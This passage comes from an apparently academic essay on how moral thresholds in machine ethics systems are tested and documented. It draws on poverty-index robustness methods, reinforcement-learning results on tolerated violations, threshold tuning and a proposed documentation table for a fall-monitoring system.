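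The same paper checks whether different versions of the index identify the same people. It divides the number of people whom both versions count as poor by the number whom at least one version does. Dropping a single indicator often left the poverty rate almost unchanged but reduced this overlap to between 0.6 and 0.8. Designers of a content filter could use the same check. If two versions each block 100 of 1,000 answers, and 60 of those are the same, the overlap is 60/140, or 0.43. Both versions block 10% of the answers, but 80 answers are blocked by one version and allowed by the other.

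Azpitarte, Gallegos and Yalonetzky (2020) object in *On the Robustness of Multidimensional Counting Poverty Orderings* that researchers usually test a limited and arbitrary set of cut-offs and weights. They derive conditions under which a poverty comparison holds for a broad class of these choices. Arbitrary testing is a bigger worry in machine ethics, where a company might test its own levels and could pick a range that gives a flattering result.

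A ranking of countries is good if it is 95% stable, but the unstable 5% of a car's decisions could be the ones in which it hits someone, so designers should list the decisions that change with the level. A result can also look stable because no action can meet the levels tested. In the earlier choice among three actions, the lexicographic rule picked A at every privacy threshold above 7, including those too high for any action to meet.

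### Tests in machine ethics papers

Some machine ethics papers vary a moral level. The simulated car had three tolerances, and the HC-RLHF experiments used five harm limits. Singh and colleagues ran the most informative test, training agents to tolerate one, two or four killings of harmless animals per game.

| Killings tolerated | Average score | Average killings in the worst tenth of games |
| --- | --- | --- |
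| 1 | 34.15 | 1.04 |
| 2 | 34.00 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 33.24 | 2.10 |

Raising the tolerance above one killing led to more killings and no higher score. The small decline in the score is probably due to chance or imperfect training, since an agent doesn't have to use its whole allowance and there were only three training runs per setting. A designer could therefore drop the higher tolerances and focus on the choice between zero and one. The score with a tolerance of zero was 30.9, but Singh and colleagues also raised the penalty for each killing from 1 to 10 for that setting, so comparing it with the other scores doesn't isolate the effect of the tolerance.

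They did not vary the definition of a violation, although it sets moral thresholds just as the number of permitted violations does. Cutting wood counted as a violation after the eighth unit, and killing a hostile creature counted only if it had been more than five tiles away. An agent without ethical training almost never broke the distance rule, so the rule had little to prevent. It might have had more to prevent if the limit had been three tiles.

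Other papers vary something other than the level. Kolker and colleagues varied the moral theories and their ranking, and ran each configuration five times to measure the average running time. Pandit and colleagues varied the penalty for exceeding their limit. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) reports that its search is robust to most learning rates and to the number of gradients it uses. The learning rate and number of gradients affect how well a program finds an acceptable policy, whereas a moral level determines which policies are acceptable.

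A threshold can also interfere with training. *LPPG-RL* (2025) criticizes earlier lexicographic methods, including Tercan and Prabhu's, because their thresholds must match the scale of the rewards and need repeated tuning. It proposes a method that balances the objectives automatically, which would make training easier. Designers who tune a threshold until training works may not notice that they have also changed a moral requirement.

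A more general drawback of tuning is that engineers see only the versions they happen to try. For this reason, Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, call it "semi-blind" to adjust a reward until the behavior looks acceptable. In their example, a controller has to engage a wet clutch quickly and smoothly. One study got acceptable results with a single reward, but a later study found better controllers by comparing several ways of combining the two goals. Hayes and colleagues would show decision-makers the whole set of trade-offs, partly so that engineers don't make important choices for them. A map of flip points similarly shows decision-makers the thresholds at which the decision changes.

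### What to publish

Svegliato and colleagues call for "ethical documentation" that sets out a system's moral requirements and their limits. Their example is a car manual that warns owners if the car takes account of pedestrians but not wildlife. For each threshold, the documentation should give the level, its source, the range over which the decision stays the same, and what would prompt a revision. An entry for the monitoring system, based on an invented test of 500 simulated falls, might look like this.

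| Item | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Level | At least 90% of falls noticed within ten minutes |
| Source | Round number chosen by the designers |
| Current choice | Triggered camera |
| Range | Same choice above 72% and up to 91%, if the video limit is at least 20 minutes and ties go to the least video |
| Measurement | 91% in 500 simulated falls, standard error 1.3 points, about a 22% chance that the true figure is below 90% |
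| If nothing passes | Ask the man, and use the triggered camera until he answers |
| Reasons to revise | A new sensor, a missed fall, a change in his health, or a complaint about the video |

The entry is short enough for the man and his daughter to read, and it makes the weak points easy to find. The source is poor, and the choice is one percentage point from a flip point. A company may not want to publish that, but if it publishes only a range in which the decision stays the same, readers can't tell whether it left out a flip point just outside that range. The company should publish the full table of combinations as well.

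The reasons to revise should be specific enough that someone can tell when they apply. If a new sensor detected 93% of falls with 15 minutes of video, it would beat the triggered camera on both measures, and the designers would have to redo the table even if nobody had questioned the 90% level.
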